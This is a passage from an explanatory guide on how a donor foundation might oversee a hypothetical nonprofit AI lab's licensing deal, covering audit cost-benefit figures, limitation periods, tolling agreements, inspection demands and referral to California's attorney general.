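| Original figures | $6.5 million | $4.5 million | 5.7% |
| Management picks the files, so the audit finds drift only 30% of the time | $2.8 million | $0.8 million | 13.3% |
| The chance of drift is 5% | $1.75 million | −$0.25 million | 5.7% |
| Acting in time would gain only $10 million | $1.3 million | −$0.7 million | 28.6% |
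| The audit delays a product, raising its total cost to $7 million | $6.5 million | −$0.5 million | 20% |

The $50 million gain is the most doubtful input. It should include only what the overseer could change by acting, so it is close to zero for an overseer who would do nothing with a bad result. It also depends on acting soon, since the investor may use the licence to build a business that a judge would be reluctant to disrupt. Some losses to a mission, such as research that nobody publishes, have no obvious price. An overseer who can't estimate the gain can instead calculate how large it must be to justify the audit. With an 18.5% chance of drift and a 70% chance of detection, a $2 million audit is worth buying if finding the drift would be worth more than about $15.4 million.

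An overseer should try any much cheaper step before paying for an audit. Suppose a lawyer could persuade Northmere to show her the licence, at a cost of $50,000, and reading it would have a 50% chance of exposing any drift. If she found nothing, the chance of drift would fall to about 10%. An audit with a 70% chance of finding any drift she had missed would still be worth $3.6 million, so the foundation would lose little by trying the lawyer first. Waiting can also make sense if a public filing that would answer the question is due in two months and the legal deadline is two years away.

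### Close, escalate or preserve

After each answer, the overseer should close the file if the document answers the question, or if another step would take more effort than it could be worth. The SEC encourages staff to close an investigation as soon as they can see that nobody broke the law, and to write a short memo on what they did and why they stopped. The foundation's memo should also list the facts that would lead it to reopen the matter. Its letter to Northmere should say only that it has no further questions about this licence, because it hasn't checked whether Northmere has kept to its mission. The SEC similarly states in its closing letters that they do not exonerate anyone.

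Escalation makes sense when managers won't answer a serious question. The nonprofit's board can order them to hand over the licence, which is faster than a lawsuit. But directors who approved the licence may defend it, and managers may be less open with the foundation afterwards.

If the evidence is serious but incomplete, the foundation should preserve its claim while it keeps investigating. It can also go to the board. An overseer who does neither and leaves the matter open will use up time without learning anything.

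### Talks do not stop the clock

Suppose the audit finds that Northmere sold the licence for far less than it was worth. The chief executive apologises and offers to renegotiate with the investor. The talks go well for two years, but by themselves they don't extend the foundation's deadline to sue.

In a Delaware case described in the National Law Review, a shareholder named Akrout asked when he would get his dividends. He said the company told him it had no money and that he should "be patient". The court held that this fell "well short" of a reason to pause the three-year limit, partly because nobody had assured him that he would ever be paid. Safford (2018) draws a similar lesson from the Chois' defeat in California.

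Negotiations can sometimes help a late claimant through estoppel, which prevents a defendant from relying on the time limit. The legal research company Alexi quotes a 1987 California decision, *DeRose v. Carswell*, in which the court said that the usual case involves negotiations that lead one side to believe the claims will settle. But in a 2019 decision that Alexi also quotes, the court warned that settlement offers do not automatically create an estoppel. An overseer should save emails from any negotiations, but plan as if they will not excuse a late claim.

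In Germany, by contrast, negotiations suspend the limitation period until one side refuses to continue, according to IHK, a German chamber of commerce. The claimant then has at least three months to sue. A European donor to an American lab could easily assume, wrongly, that the same rule applies.

### Signing a tolling agreement

A tolling agreement lets both sides keep talking without this risk. A lab may sign because the alternative is an immediate public lawsuit. Law360's *What If SEC Tolling Agreements Are Unenforceable In Court?* explains that companies usually agree when the SEC asks, fearing that its staff will otherwise rush to judgment. A donor has less leverage than the SEC, so it should ask while it still has time to carry out the threat. The foundation could propose this clause in September 2027:

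> The time from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028 will not count towards the deadline for any claim arising from Northmere's licences of models developed with the nonprofit's money. Either side may end this pause early with 60 days' written notice.

The pause would move the two-year deadline to about 1 March 2029 and the three-year deadline to about 1 March 2030. The agreement should name everyone the foundation might sue, including the nonprofit, the company, individual executives and the investor, and each of them should sign it. If the investor doesn't sign, the foundation's deadlines for suing it won't move. The clause describes the claims by their facts because a list of legal labels might omit one that the foundation's lawyers later want to use.

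Shorter pauses keep pressure on both sides. SEC staff normally start with a pause of up to 90 days and need a more senior official's approval to extend it. They also have instructions not to let an agreement slow their work. But short pauses take more work to renew, and somebody can forget to renew one.

Under fynk's *Tolling agreement template*, either side can end the pause by written notice, and the time limit starts running again when the termination takes effect. If the foundation signed on 20 February 2028, it would have only ten days left to file its two-year claim once the pause ended, compared with five months if it signed in October.

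A tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit for suing, can't be relied on to rescue a claim that is already late. Boranian, a legal blogger, describes a claimant who joined one on 3 February 2014. She lost because the defendant had expressly kept any time-limit defence it already had. Boranian attributed the loss to the agreement's clear wording and her lawyer's "faulty calendaring".

Under California law, a person can waive a time-limit defence only in a signed written document (Public.Law, *CA Civ Proc Code Section 360.5*). A waiver signed before the deadline lasts at most four years beyond it, though the parties can renew it. In *SOS Co., Inc. v. E-Collar Technologies, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claimant's argument that estoppel should make an unsigned waiver binding. An email saying "don't worry about the deadline" is therefore a poor substitute for a signed agreement.

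It is less obvious that these rules also govern agreements that pause a time limit, not only those that waive it. Turner recounts in *Don Johnson Productions, Inc. v. Rysher Entertainment* that the defendants in a dispute over the television series *Nash Bridges* argued that they do. An overseer can avoid the argument by getting the agreement signed and renewing it within four years.

### Inspection demands

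A shareholder, unlike the foundation, can demand a Delaware company's records, but sending the demand may not pause the time limit for suing. In April 2022 the drug company Axsome disclosed problems with its application to sell a migraine treatment. Two shareholders later conceded that the disclosure had put them on notice, but they waited three years to demand records. A lawyer for one emailed a demand on 24 April 2025, and the other sent one on 2 May. Axsome handed over documents in September, and both shareholders sued within two weeks.

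Vice Chancellor Will (2026) dismissed *In re Axsome Therapeutics, Inc. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. She held that the shareholders should have sued by 22 April 2025, and that neither their demands to inspect documents nor months of talks about those demands had paused the time limit. A lawsuit to enforce their right to inspect might have paused it, if they had pursued it diligently. Another Delaware judge had written in 2022 that shareholders should get credit for a demand that produces documents without a lawsuit. Will replied that shareholders have time to sue if the company cooperates promptly, and can go to court if it delays. Her argument is persuasive for someone who starts early, but it encourages extra lawsuits, which the other judge wanted to avoid.

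Even an inspection lawsuit may not pause the deadline for filing the main lawsuit. Reed Smith (2022) reports that the investors in *Deane v. Maginn* lost the pause because they pursued their inspection suit too slowly. Shearman's *Third Circuit Holds That Statutes Of Limitation* reports that in *Norman v. Elkin*, a federal appeals court found no general rule against pausing the deadline for a shareholder who was already suspicious when the inspection suit began. A trial judge then accepted the pause for the minority shareholder in 2018, while noting that Delaware had "no hard and fast rule", according to A&O Shearman's *District Of Delaware Finds Successful Section 220 Action Tolled* (2018). A shareholder should therefore send the demand in the first month, go to court if the company stalls, and still plan to file the main lawsuit by the original deadline.

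### Referral and filing suit

The foundation can also refer the licence to California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue under the California Government Code. A referral costs little, and it is often the best choice for a donor who gave without conditions and so can't sue. But a referral doesn't extend the foundation's own deadlines, and the attorney general may do nothing.

The attorney general's office does pursue old conduct. In March 2026 it sued over supposed youth softball charities that had allegedly raised about $3.8 million between 2014 and 2023 and spent it on personal expenses, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Files Lawsuit Against Individuals and Charities* (2026). The underpricing of an AI licence is much harder to explain to a judge, so the foundation should send the office the contract, the valuation and a one-page chronology.

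California's attorney general can also let a private person bring the case by granting them relator status. FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 7142* sets out this option for nonprofits that hold charitable assets but are run for their members. Section 5142, which Gonzalez Rogers applied to OpenAI, is the equivalent for charities.

The foundation can file suit without anyone's agreement, and filing preserves the claims in the complaint against the defendants it names. The foundation can then ask the court to pause the case while talks continue. If Northmere hasn't signed a tolling agreement by 1 December 2027, the foundation's lawyers should start drafting the complaint and file it by 1 February 2028. A lawsuit is public and expensive, and one based on thin evidence may fail quickly. Once it has filed, the foundation should not withdraw the suit without a signed tolling agreement, because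 the deadline could pass before it sues again.

### False alarms and working relations

If overseers audited labs at the break-even point, a 5.7% chance of drift, about 94 of every 100 audited labs would not have drifted. At an 18.5% chance, more than 80 would not have. Managers at those labs might become more guarded. If the foundation thinks an audit would do more than $4.5 million of damage to its relationship with Northmere, it should choose a gentler step.

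Overseers can reduce the damage by making questions routine. If the foundation asks every lab it funds about exclusive licences each January, the same question in March will seem less like an accusation and be less likely to expose an employee. Managers should also see an audit's findings before anyone acts on them, because a licence that looks cheap may have come with free computing power.

If several warnings of one kind turn out to be harmless, the overseer should demand more evidence before acting on that kind again, but not before acting on other kinds. For example, ten mistaken complaints about delayed publications don't justify ignoring a report that the nonprofit has lost its power to appoint directors.

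Suppose the audit instead finds that Northmere's licence lasts one year, that the investor paid a fair price, and that the lab has scheduled the research for publication after the licence ends. The foundation has spent $2 million on a false alarm, but the audit was worth commissioning given what the foundation knew in March. It closes the matter in writing, thanks Northmere's staff for their time, and puts the publication date in its calendar.
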